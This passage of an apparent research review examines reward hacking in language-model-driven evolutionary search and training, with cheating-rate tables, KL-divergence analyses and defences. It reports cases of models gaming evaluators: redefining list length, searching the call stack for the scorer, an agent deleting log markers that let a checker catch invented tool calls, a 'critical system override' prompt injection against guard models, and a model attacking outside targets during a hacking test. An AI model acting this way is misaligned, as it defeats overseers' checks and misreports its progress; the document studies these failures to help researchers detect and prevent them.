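A single sample averages 0.49. The average peaks at 0.81, when $n$ is 9 or 10. By $n=100$ it has dropped to 0.36, which is worse than not selecting at all, even though the search has moved only 3.6 nats. If the exploits were one in a million instead, the best $n$ would be about 1,000 and the average would reach 0.998. In this example the best $n$ is roughly one over the square root of the exploits' probability, so rarer exploits allow far more selection before the average starts to fall.

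Khalaf and colleagues propose stopping at the threshold. Their method, HedgeTune, uses examples with both measured and true scores to find the right $n$, or the right degree of randomness in choosing the winner. This works if someone can measure true quality on a representative sample. An exploit absent from the sample would not affect the estimate.

Softer selection has had mixed results elsewhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates per decision, the softened version of best-of-n helped only modestly. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

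*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism, which means discounting uncertain scores. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the pessimistic version kept improving. But like CbAS, pessimism needs a measure of how uncertain each score is, which a test suite doesn't provide.

### How often models cheat without a search

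One can estimate $p(C)$ for code exploits by giving models tasks and counting how often they cheat. Researchers usually choose tasks that are likely to elicit cheating, so the measured rates are much higher than in everyday use.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents hard programming problems and left the tests where the agents could read and edit them. On nine ambiguous problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the stated rules. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some of the hardest tasks of a hacking benchmark. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems. The last column below shows the divergence if the model cheated every time, assuming its original cheating rate is the same on every task. If that rate varies between tasks, the average divergence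 is higher.

| Test | Model | Cheating rate | Cost of always cheating (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered test, real software (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 76% | 0.27 |
| Altered test, short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 2.9% | 3.5 |
| Clear problems, hardcoded answers (Gabor and colleagues) | GPT-5 in Codex | 0.7% | 5.0 |
| Ambiguous problems, hardcoded answers (Gabor and colleagues) | GPT-5 in Codex | 44% | 0.8 |
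| Impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 1.0 |
| Planted shortcut (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 0.6 |
| Planted shortcut (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | unknown |

GPT-5 appears four times, with cheating rates from under 1% to 76%, so a model doesn't have a single probability of cheating. The prompt alone can account for a difference that large. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions from the loosest wording, which asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, to the strictest, which told it to stop and report a flawed test. An evolutionary prompt that shows a score and asks for a higher one is probably closer to the loosest wording.

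Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed, which is a little like a search. Averaged over all models, this raised cheating on contradictory tests in real software from 33% to 38%, so feedback wasn't the main cause of the cheating.

More recent models still cheat on hard tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects, in a sealed environment with the real fix removed. On 18 of the tasks, at least one model searched for the answer instead of working it out, for instance in the project's stored history or elsewhere on the disk. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this, and some of the searches counted might be innocent.

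The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui's inference that recent Claude models no longer have the problem seems too broad, since Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reported "record cheating" by another Claude model on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws.

Even a low rate matters when a search makes many attempts. In tests for OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At 2 in 500, a batch of 512 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of including at least one such attack.

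When a search selects on test results, the share of cheats among passing programs matters more than their share among all programs. If a model solves a problem honestly 1% of the time and cheats its way past the tests 2% of the time, two thirds of its passing programs are cheats. The tilt toward higher scores multiplies the probability of both groups by the same factor, so with strong selection, two thirds of the final outputs are cheats too. Staying close to the pretrained model preserves its ratio of honest to dishonest solutions with equal scores, and on hard problems that ratio can be low because honest solutions are rare.

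### Training changes the prior

A search that uses a current model as its operator stays near a model that has usually gone through reinforcement learning already. If that training maximized a reward $r$ with a KL penalty, its ideal result is a tilt of the earlier model $p_0$. A search that then selects on a score $f$, with a penalty toward the trained model, aims for

$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{\beta_1 r(y)}\,e^{\beta_2 f(y)}.$$

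If the training reward and the search score both favor the same trick, training and search each make it more likely, but the search's penalty counts only the increase from search. Suppose training raised a trick's probability from 0.1% to 20%. A policy that always used the trick would be 6.9 nats from the earlier model but only 1.6 nats from the trained one.

People rarely write programs that recognize a particular test and return the expected answer, so a model trained only on human text has relatively few examples to imitate. Training on test results can make such programs common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. Exploits became more frequent in all four models, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings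 and 43% in the others.

Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. The earlier models were also not pure models of human text. The pair with the smallest increase started from a model already fine-tuned on the output of two reasoning models.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks how cheating changes across the stages of training in an environment built to allow it. The paper then tests the models on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose after fine-tuning in every model. The highest share was 41%, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after reinforcement learning.

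Gui suspects that models learned to search for answers in training environments that accidentally contained them. This would explain why the models kept searching in an environment that contained none, but the evidence is indirect because Gui couldn't inspect the training.

Training can also make exploits less likely. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions when training GPT-6 Astra, and Astra never tried the planted shortcut that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 55.4% of runs. The two models differ in many other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. But a search that uses Sol could try the shortcut every time while diverging from Sol by about 0.6 nats, which even a tight limit on divergence would allow.

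## Which evaluator flaws have language-model-driven searches exploited?

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve over three months and more than 2,300 experiments, and report that reward hacking was a frequent failure pattern. One participant described a program that returned a custom version of Python's list type with length redefined.

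That trick works because Python finds an object's length by calling a method defined by the object's class. An evaluator that measures the length of such an output therefore runs the candidate's code and uses whatever number it returns. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, but the exploit still works because the evaluator receives the redefined method along with the output.

Another participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Bäuerle and colleagues logged every experiment but don't report how many exploits they found, so the description of exploits as "frequent" is based on interviews and messages.

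### A length that nobody checked

A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of its prompt. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding most of them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for policies that discard more than 80% of the keys and values and still let the model answer questions about a long text. The evaluator scored each policy by the model's accuracy but did not check how many keys and values the policy had kept.

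Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 when set to discard 88% of tokens, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with nothing discarded. This looked suspicious, so Poudel and colleagues inspected the tokens and found that both policies kept all of them. The original code moved the k most important tokens to the end of a list and returned the last k. The language model writing the policies had dropped the few characters that cut the list, so the code returned every token. With those characters restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, against 84.6 for the best policy in the paper.

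The same exploit reappeared in a longer run. At iteration 1,073 the best program scored 90.7, about half a point below the paper's best policy under the same conditions. By iteration 1,264 a new best program scored 95.6, but the model had again removed the cut, this time from a function outside the section marked as editable. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them. The exploit displaced the legitimate program from iteration 1,073, which the search did not retain.

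Forgetting to truncate a list is an ordinary programming mistake. Nobody measured the surprisal of these edits, but a bias toward the model's usual output seems unlikely to suppress them. A blind operator that deletes random pieces of code could have made the same change, and selection would have made the buggy program win in either case.

### Candidates that reach into the evaluator

In the CloudCast task, a program plans how to copy data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. A program whose plan costs $c$ dollars scores $1/(1+c)$. For *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) read the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for this task and found some that did not work out a plan from the information provided. One searched the call stack, the chain of functions running at that moment, for functions whose names suggested a simulator or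 an evaluator. It then tried to use them to test plans while it was running and keep the best.

A candidate program that runs in the same process as the evaluator can use the evaluator's simulator to choose a plan. The plan may really score well in the simulation, but the program would be useless anywhere the simulator isn't running.

Genuine programs levelled off at a score of about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Exploits typically scored above 0.015, which corresponds to a cost below about $66, so Sakarvadia and colleagues excluded every program above that score. The rule is crude because it would exclude a genuine program that cut the cost by 40% and keep an exploit that cut it by 10%. They also applied it after the runs, when an exploit could already have served as a parent.

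*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. One test aimed to stop an agent from pretending to have used a tool. The software wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran, and a checker flagged an invented tool call if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent removed the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect invented calls. The agent scored highly without solving the problem. An earlier agent in the same experiment had made genuine but partial progress.

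In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to speed up programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Users tested the programs and found that some of the reported speed-ups were not real. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company also made the evaluator stricter.

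### Scores that describe the wrong problem

An evaluator can also run exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the problem of finding the fewest triangles a graph can contain, given the share of possible edges it has. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, a curve that gives the minimum for each share of edges. Each candidate program returned 100 graphs, and each graph gave one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search tried to minimize.

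The area soon fell below that of the proven optimum. Every graph in the answer was valid, and the error came from the straight lines drawn between points. Where the true curve bulges upward, a straight line between two points on it passes below the curve, through combinations that no graph can achieve. The search had spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a bound, based on how fast the curve can rise, that is never below the true answer. The search then converged on the correct curve. They caught the error because they already knew the optimum, but on an open problem they might have mistaken the earlier score for a discovery.

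Evaluators that tolerate small numerical errors can also be exploited. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits such as degenerate solutions and overly lenient scoring of approximate solutions. One task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first checker accepted distances that were only nearly equal. A program can pass such a check by placing vertices very close together, so that their distances from any other vertex are almost the same.

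The published version of the score fixes the polygon's diameter at 1 and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. This multiplies the error by a million for a polygon whose shortest side is 0.001. With this rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant vertices but none with four.

Any implicit regularization from the language model would act on the code it writes, but numerical exploits like this one arise in the numbers that the code finds. In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that searched for the mathematical object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than writing the object itself. One program could try millions of constructions. Even a conventional optimizer, which the model often writes, will find a gap in a tolerance if there is one, so a program can have low surprisal even though no person would propose its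 output.

### Language models inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two tasks in which evolved programs could question other language models. In the first, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It earned 1,000 units for a correct guess and lost 10 for each question to an "oracle" model that knew the function. Each program faced about a hundred functions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle.

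Georgiev and colleagues had told the oracle never to reveal the function. Eventually, the evolved programs asked questions in a form that sometimes made the oracle restate the function in full while working out its answer. The best programs got it to do this as quickly as possible. They fixed the leak by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". The new version still beat programs without access to language models, but the oracle's answers were often wrong.

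The second task was a logic puzzle with three guards, some of whom lie, and a top prize of $110. Within minutes, the search found a strategy that wins the top prize every time if the guards follow their rules. It earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on its convoluted questions. Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. Telling a guard to answer as if it were the truthful one earned $98, and falsely claiming a system error earned $103. A message saying that a "critical system override" had suspended the guard's personality earned the full $110.

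Each step toward the exploit raised the score, as in the stepping-stone example, so a search could get there without writing the final message from scratch. The model's knowledge of how people write also made this exploit easier to reach, because the message is fluent English in a well-known style called prompt injection, and AlphaEvolve's own notes used that name for the plan. An operator that substituted random words would almost never have produced the message.

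### Exploits found by blind operators

Searches with blind variation operators have been exploiting flaws in their evaluators for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures. Some creatures gained speed from numerical errors in the physics simulator. One braking system evolved for landing aircraft applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded hardly any force.

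These accidents are very different from a program that inspects the call stack or a message that announces a system override. To produce either one, a blind operator would have to assemble several lines of working code or a coherent paragraph by chance, usually with no reward until most of it was in place. This suggests that a language model changes which exploits a search can reach and may make some of them more likely.

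However, the candidates differed as well as the operators. A simulated creature consists of a body and a controller, so no operator could produce one that examines a call stack. When blind operators edited programs, they found exploits much like the ones above. GenProg, which repairs bugs by rearranging and deleting existing statements, made a sorting program return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave it a perfect score. This is close to what the agent did when it removed the log markers. Searches driven by language models have also found numerical exploits, as with the polygons.

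So the kind of exploit may depend mostly on what a candidate can do, rather than on who or what wrote it. Separating the two explanations would require running a blind operator and a language model against the same flawed evaluator with equal budgets, which none of the studies above did. Choosing the budget would be awkward, because a random edit takes almost no compute and usually breaks the program.

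### How exploits come to light

Researchers noticed most of these exploits because a score was implausibly high. It beat a proven optimum, matched the uncompressed model or rose far above anything a legitimate program had reached. An exploit that improved a score by 2% would have looked like progress. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent extreme exploits, and we cannot tell how many mild ones remain in published results.

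Reported exploits are also a selected sample, because a developer has to look for an exploit, recognize it and decide to write about it. Lehman and colleagues gathered stories that had surprised researchers, so their collection is weak evidence of how often a typical run goes wrong. Most accounts of searches with language models also don't report how often exploits occurred. Georgiev and colleagues worked on 67 problems and describe a few exploits in detail, but they don't say how many problems had one. Poudel and colleagues report exploits in two runs out of four, and Oved and colleagues found the extreme version of the transaction exploit in two runs out of 40. Those rates are specific to the evaluators used and their flaws.

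The best counts come from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026). In their system, Vesper, a coding agent that can read files and run code writes each new program for the circle-packing task. A second agent reviews every scored candidate and keeps suspected exploits from becoming parents. In some runs, the first agent could also consult a database of earlier attempts. Each row of the table combines two runs for each condition, and the scores are sums of the circles' radii.

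| Model writing the programs | Database | Rejected as exploits | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Rejected programs never became parents, so the percentages in the third column approximate the chance that a single edit turns an apparently legitimate program into an exploit. If edits were independent, a rate of 7.8% would give a 91% chance of at least one exploit in 30 edits. The model was not being trained on the score, so exploits can be fairly typical edits even without such training, at least for this model, task and set of tools.

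Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more. The smaller model also did all the reviewing, so it might have missed exploits in its own programs. The runs without review make that less likely, because the larger model's programs still reached impossible scores above 10 billion, while the smaller model's best scores were all plausible. But the comparison covers only two models on one task, with two runs per condition.

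Poudel and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They recommend a strong reasoning model as the operator because, they argue, it is more likely to respect a rule that the software doesn't enforce. They did not test this, and the exploits they reported came from a mid-sized open model with reasoning turned off. Both lessons could be right, since a stronger model may be better at following a stated rule and also at finding a gap that no rule mentions.

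### Defences and their measured effects

Checking that an output is valid before scoring it has the clearest effect. Poudel and colleagues now require a policy that selects individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number, with no duplicates and none out of range. A policy that breaks these rules is treated as invalid and gets no score, instead of a low one. The drop from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0 shows how much of the two policies' apparent quality came from the missing check. An evaluator could guard against the redefined list by requiring candidates to return plain numbers from a separate process, so that no code comes with them.

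Preventing the model from seeing or editing the evaluator also helps, though there is less evidence for this. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking functions. Poudel and colleagues recommend stating the editable region in the prompt and rejecting any edit outside it, because their markers alone did not protect the rest of the code.

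Separation can still fail if a candidate behaves differently under test. Lehman and colleagues include an anecdote in which Charles Ofria tested mutated digital organisms in an isolated environment and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop reproducing in response. The experiment used no language model, and nothing in its mutation operator favoured deception.

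Researchers can verify the final answer to a mathematical problem by a stricter method than the one that guided the search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes programs that each ran for about five hours in ordinary floating-point arithmetic to find a bound on how fast computers can multiply matrices. A separate program then rounded the solution to exact fractions and replaced every logarithm with a conservative fractional estimate. Numerical error therefore can't produce a false record, although it could still cause a search to waste computing time.

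Strict verification can reduce an apparent gain. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional "sofa", a shape that can pass through a corridor with two turns, with an estimated volume of 1.84. Georgiev and colleagues could guarantee a volume of only 1.81, which is still larger than the 1.77 they estimated for the best earlier candidate.

A ceiling on the score costs almost nothing, and for some tasks one can prove it. Circles that don't overlap in a unit square have a total area of at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the radii of 26 circles satisfy

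$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\le\sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2}\le\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx 2.88.$$

In the runs without review, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3, and it can be proved that no valid packing scores that high. There is no such proof for the CloudCast limit. Neither limit would exclude an exploit with a believable score, such as a packing that scores 2.64 because its circles overlap slightly.

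Ishibashi and colleagues ran complete searches with and without a review of candidates before they became parents. The review kept impossible scores out of the pool, but the best valid score was lower with review in three of the four pairs of conditions and no higher in the fourth. Reviews use tokens, and with the larger model the search produced about a quarter fewer programs within the same budget. The unreviewed searches may also have found their best valid programs before exploits dominated the pool, or the division into five mostly separate populations may have limited the spread of exploits. In circle packing, a simple ceiling on scores removes the extreme exploits afterwards, so review might help more on a task without a known ceiling.

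In Google DeepMind's interface for AlphaEvolve, a critique agent checks the problem statement and evaluation code for known weaknesses before the run. This can prevent a flaw from spoiling a full experiment, which may take thousands of model calls over several days. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent effective against common exploits but give no figures, and new exploits still emerged during the runs. Their participants typically launched a short trial, looked at what the programs had produced, tightened the evaluator and started again.

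## Does a frozen model exploit less than one trained on the reward?

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave frozen and trained versions of one model the same flawed scores and the same number of attempts. Their test set, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are real regulations, in the wording they had before regulators closed their loopholes. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half of them in realistic settings and half in invented worlds.

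The prompt gives the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rules and a list of what earns or loses points, and includes no request for a loophole. The model then writes a plan in plain language. Gemini 3 Flash identifies the actions the plan involves, applies fixed rules about their effects and adds up the points.

Each method generated up to 60 plans per rule system. Best-of-n drew all 60 independently. Reinforcement learning ran ten rounds of six plans, with a weight update after each round and no KL penalty. After every round, Gemini turned each successful exploit into a new rule and added it to the next prompt, so later plans had to exploit different loopholes. Iterated prompting added rules in the same way but did not update the weights. EvoPrompt had the frozen model combine and mutate its own earlier plans, which makes it self-variation. The table gives results for the 32 historical systems.

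| Method | Weights | Known loopholes found | Discoveries that match a known loophole | Feasibility (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | frozen | 53.75% | 84.34% | not reported |
| Iterated prompting | frozen | 42.81% | 79.32% | 2.78 |
| EvoPrompt | frozen | 53.44% | 78.73% | 1.91 |
| Reinforcement learning | trained | 61.25% | 90.85% | 2.80 |

The trained model found the most loopholes, but the frozen one also exploited the rules readily. The percentages are consistent with ten known loopholes per system, in which case the trained model found 196 of 320 and best-of-n found 172. EvoPrompt found about as many as best-of-n, but its plans were less feasible. Liu and colleagues think EvoPrompt often invented institutional details.

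Gemini also judged which plans matched which loopholes. To check this, two people independently labeled a sample of 100 pairs. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini agreed with the final human labels on 93 pairs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The matching is therefore about as reliable as human judgment, though broad plans are hard to classify. People also checked Gemini's translations of plans into actions and accepted 90% of them.

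The ranking changed on the planted loopholes. In the invented worlds, best-of-n found 60.6% and the trained model found 52.1%. In the realistic settings, EvoPrompt and the trained model were nearly tied, at 52.4% and 52.0%. The flaws in these systems cluster around the planted loophole, so continuing to adapt after the first discoveries helps less.

### Restraint or weaker search

A method may find few loopholes because the model avoids them or because it keeps writing similar plans. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation for best-of-n and iterated prompting, saying that both stay close to what the initial model already writes. This supports the claim that a frozen search stays near its starting model, but not that staying near it prevents exploits, since more than half of the known loopholes could still be reached.

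A frozen search shows restraint only if it exploits less than a trained one while making as much legitimate progress. SocioHack doesn't score legitimate progress separately, but other work suggests that freezing the weights reduces that too. Yuksekgonul and colleagues searched for a fast GPU program for a matrix operation with and without weight updates, choosing parents by the same rule in both cases. The best program took 1,203 microseconds with updates and 2,061 without. If a frozen search is worse at finding genuine improvements, we should expect it to find fewer exploits as well.

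SocioHack's results also make it doubtful that weight updates caused the whole gap. One plan can use several loopholes at once, and the first discovery in each system covered on average 44.4% of the known loopholes with reinforcement learning, 33.8% with best-of-n and 31.9% with iterated prompting. Reinforcement learning therefore led best-of-n by 10.6 points at the first discovery and by 7.5 points at the end. The first six plans come from the original weights, so if training were the main cause, the lead should start near zero and grow. Unless first discoveries usually came several rounds into a run, something else in the set-up must account for part of the difference.

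The other detail comes from a test of training-time restraints on three of the historical systems. The trained model found 70% of the known loopholes without any restraint, and 67% when its learned weight changes were erased after every third update. The changes that built up over a run therefore seem to have contributed little to finding loopholes, at least in these three systems.

An explicit KL penalty had no clear effect either. At five weights from 0.001 to 0.5, the model found between 67% and 73%, with no trend. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the unpenalized model had changed after its ten updates. If it had hardly changed, there was little for the penalty to limit. A plan that uses a loophole is also fluent text about permitted actions, so the model may have been fairly likely to write one from the start. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.3 had the largest effect,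 reducing the figure to 57%, but only by making the plans less varied.

These runs also give a rough estimate of how much results vary by chance. If the five penalty weights made no difference, the spread among them implies that chance moves one run's result in one system by about 9 percentage points. The difference between two methods, averaged over 32 systems, would then vary by about 2 points. The 7.5-point gap is therefore probably not due to chance variation between runs, though this doesn't show what caused it.

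### When survivors train the operator

In a frozen search, survivors influence the next generation only through the prompt. Training on survivors changes how the model edits, and also what it writes when the prompt contains only the task. Suppose a frozen model removes a certain trick in half of its edits. It will keep removing it at that rate for as long as the search runs. A trained model will remove the trick less and less often, because keeping it earns a higher reward.

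Three systems combine evolutionary search with training of this kind. EvoTune, from *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025), uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output with others written for the same prompt. The third system, TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul and colleagues), trains a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, as does EvoTune.

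| System | When it updates the model | Restraint | Trained against frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTune | every 3,200 outputs, restarting from the original weights | KL penalty, weight 0.4 | bin packing, gap from optimum: 3.73 against 4.35 |
| ThetaEvolve | every 512 programs | no KL penalty | circle packing, mean score: 2.35 against 2.10 |
| TTT-Discover | every 512 attempts | KL penalty | GPU program: 1,203 against 2,061 microseconds |

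The EvoTune row is for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the ThetaEvolve row is for a model with 1.5 billion. The frozen ThetaEvolve runs had three times as many steps as the trained ones and still scored lower. None of the three papers counts how often the frozen and trained versions exploited a flaw.

ThetaEvolve contains a small accidental test. Its circle-packing checker lets circles overlap by up to a millionth, and Wang and colleagues treat the strict version as a separate task, for which they shrink the circles slightly. With a stronger model of 8 billion parameters, the best trained run scored 2.6359857 under the lenient checker and the best frozen run scored 2.6359834. Their best strict packing scores 2.6359831. Enlarging every radius by half a millionth would add 0.000013 to the score, several times the trained run's lead, and still pass the lenient check. Both runs could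 use the tolerance, so the trained run may have scored higher by using slightly more of it and not by finding a better arrangement.

Training contributed little in these systems when the model couldn't build on earlier programs. TTT-Discover without reuse of earlier solutions reached 5,274 microseconds, barely better than the 5,352 from 25,600 independent samples. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training did worse than their search with a frozen model when it always started from the initial program. Training the model and building on good earlier programs seem to work together, so an exploit that takes several steps should be easiest to reach when a search does both.

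The new habits can also carry over to other tasks. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on circle packing, froze it, and used it to search on two other problems, where it did better on average than the original model. A frozen operator can therefore have habits it learned from an earlier score, and some of those habits could be exploits if that score rewarded them.

### What the penalties measure

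The KL penalty in TTT-Discover subtracts

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a\mid s)}$$

from an output's training signal, where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $a$ is the new output and $s$ is the solution it starts from. Both probabilities depend on $s$. The penalty therefore keeps the trained model near the original model's edit distribution, not near what the original would write from the bare task.

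If the parent already contains an exploit, the original model would probably copy most of the parent, exploit included, so a trained model that does the same incurs almost no penalty. The penalty applies to changes in how the model edits, so the population of parents can drift without being penalized. EvoTune's penalty has the same limitation, because its prompts contain two earlier programs. Adding an explicit penalty to an evolutionary loop therefore doesn't provide the same restraint as it does in ordinary training, where the prompt contains only the task.

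TTT-Discover also controls how strongly each update favours high scores. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, TTT-Discover chooses $\beta$ separately for each group of attempts so that their weights are exactly $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from equal weights. That is as selective as keeping the better half of the group. This limit applies to each update, not to the whole run. If each update moved the model the full 0.69 nats, 50 updates would move it about 35 nats, though a single gradient step surely achieves less.

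EvoTune's penalty also uses the less common direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the original model and $q$ the trained one. As with redrawing, this divergence stays small as long as the trained model keeps a reasonable fraction of the original probability on ordinary outputs. Suppose the original model produces an exploit one time in a million, and the trained model produces it 90% of the time and otherwise writes as before. The divergence would be 12.1 nats in the usual direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, but only 2.3 nats in EvoTune's.

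Surina and colleagues chose this direction to preserve variety. In their test on bin packing, it produced better programs and more distinct scores than the usual direction. It suits a search that needs many different candidates, but it is a poor defence against a rare exploit.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, developed a theory of models that learn from selected samples of their own output. In each round, the current model draws $K$ outputs, and a curator picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of picked outputs. When $K$ is large, this is nearly

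$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)\,e^{f(y)},$$

the same recursion that makes small steps add up in an estimation-of-distribution algorithm. Repeated rounds concentrate the model on the highest-scoring outputs it can produce. No step in this process computes a gradient of the score, yet the process maximizes it, along with any error it contains.

Ferbach and colleagues also studied loops that include original data in every round. A short calculation shows how much is enough. Let a share $r$ of the training data come from the original distribution $p$ and the rest from curated outputs. Picking one of $K$ candidates can't make any output more than $K$ times as likely. So if no output is currently more than $c$ times as likely as under $p$, then after the next round the factor is at most

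$$r+(1-r)Kc.$$

This limit stops growing when it equals $c$, which gives

$$c=\frac{r}{1-(1-r)K},\qquad\text{provided that } r>1-\frac1K.$$

With $K=2$ and 60% original data, no output becomes more than three times as likely as it was at the start, so the divergence stays below 1.1 nats. With $K=10$, the guarantee requires more than 90% original data. This is the same threshold as in the earlier calculation of how much of a population a search must redraw to suppress a rare exploit.

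A frozen model is like a supply of original data because its weights never absorb the selected outputs. Once training starts, the search must be designed to keep the model close to its original state. EvoTune returns to the original weights before each training phase, but it then trains on data from the continuing search, including programs that earlier trained versions wrote.

### Does training on the model's own samples keep it close?

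*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning stays near the starting model even without a penalty, and compares it with supervised fine-tuning on given answers. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the model trains on samples from its current distribution. On-policy training can only raise the probability of answers the model already writes, whereas supervised training can pull the model toward answers it would almost never have written.

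The argument is cleanest when every output either passes or fails. Let $C$ be the set of passing outputs, and let $p_C$ be the starting model restricted to $C$. For any policy $q$ that always passes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{1}{p(C)}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_C).$$

The first term is the same for every such policy, and the second is zero only when $q=p_C$. Training that keeps the model's own passing samples and fits them exactly produces $p_C$, the nearest policy that always passes. After that, every sample earns the same reward, so the training signal vanishes.

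ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover use a graded score with no natural stopping point. A slightly better program always earns more, so on-policy updates can keep changing the model for as long as it finds improvements. The argument doesn't cover EvoTune, which is off-policy because it reuses programs from every earlier phase. Real training also takes approximate steps from limited samples, and accidental changes can accumulate.

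The nearest passing policy, $p_C$, can still cheat, because it keeps cheating and honest solutions in their original proportions. On-policy training may explain why a trained model forgets little, but that doesn't explain why the model wouldn't exploit a flaw in the reward.

### Random changes to the weights

The remaining rival explanation involves an evolutionary method in which no model writes the variations. Evolution strategies add random noise to a model's weights, score the altered models and move the weights toward the better ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each iteration creates 30 noisy copies of the model and rescales their rewards $R_n$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $\varepsilon_n$ as the noise added to copy $n$, before scaling, the update is

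$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}R_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

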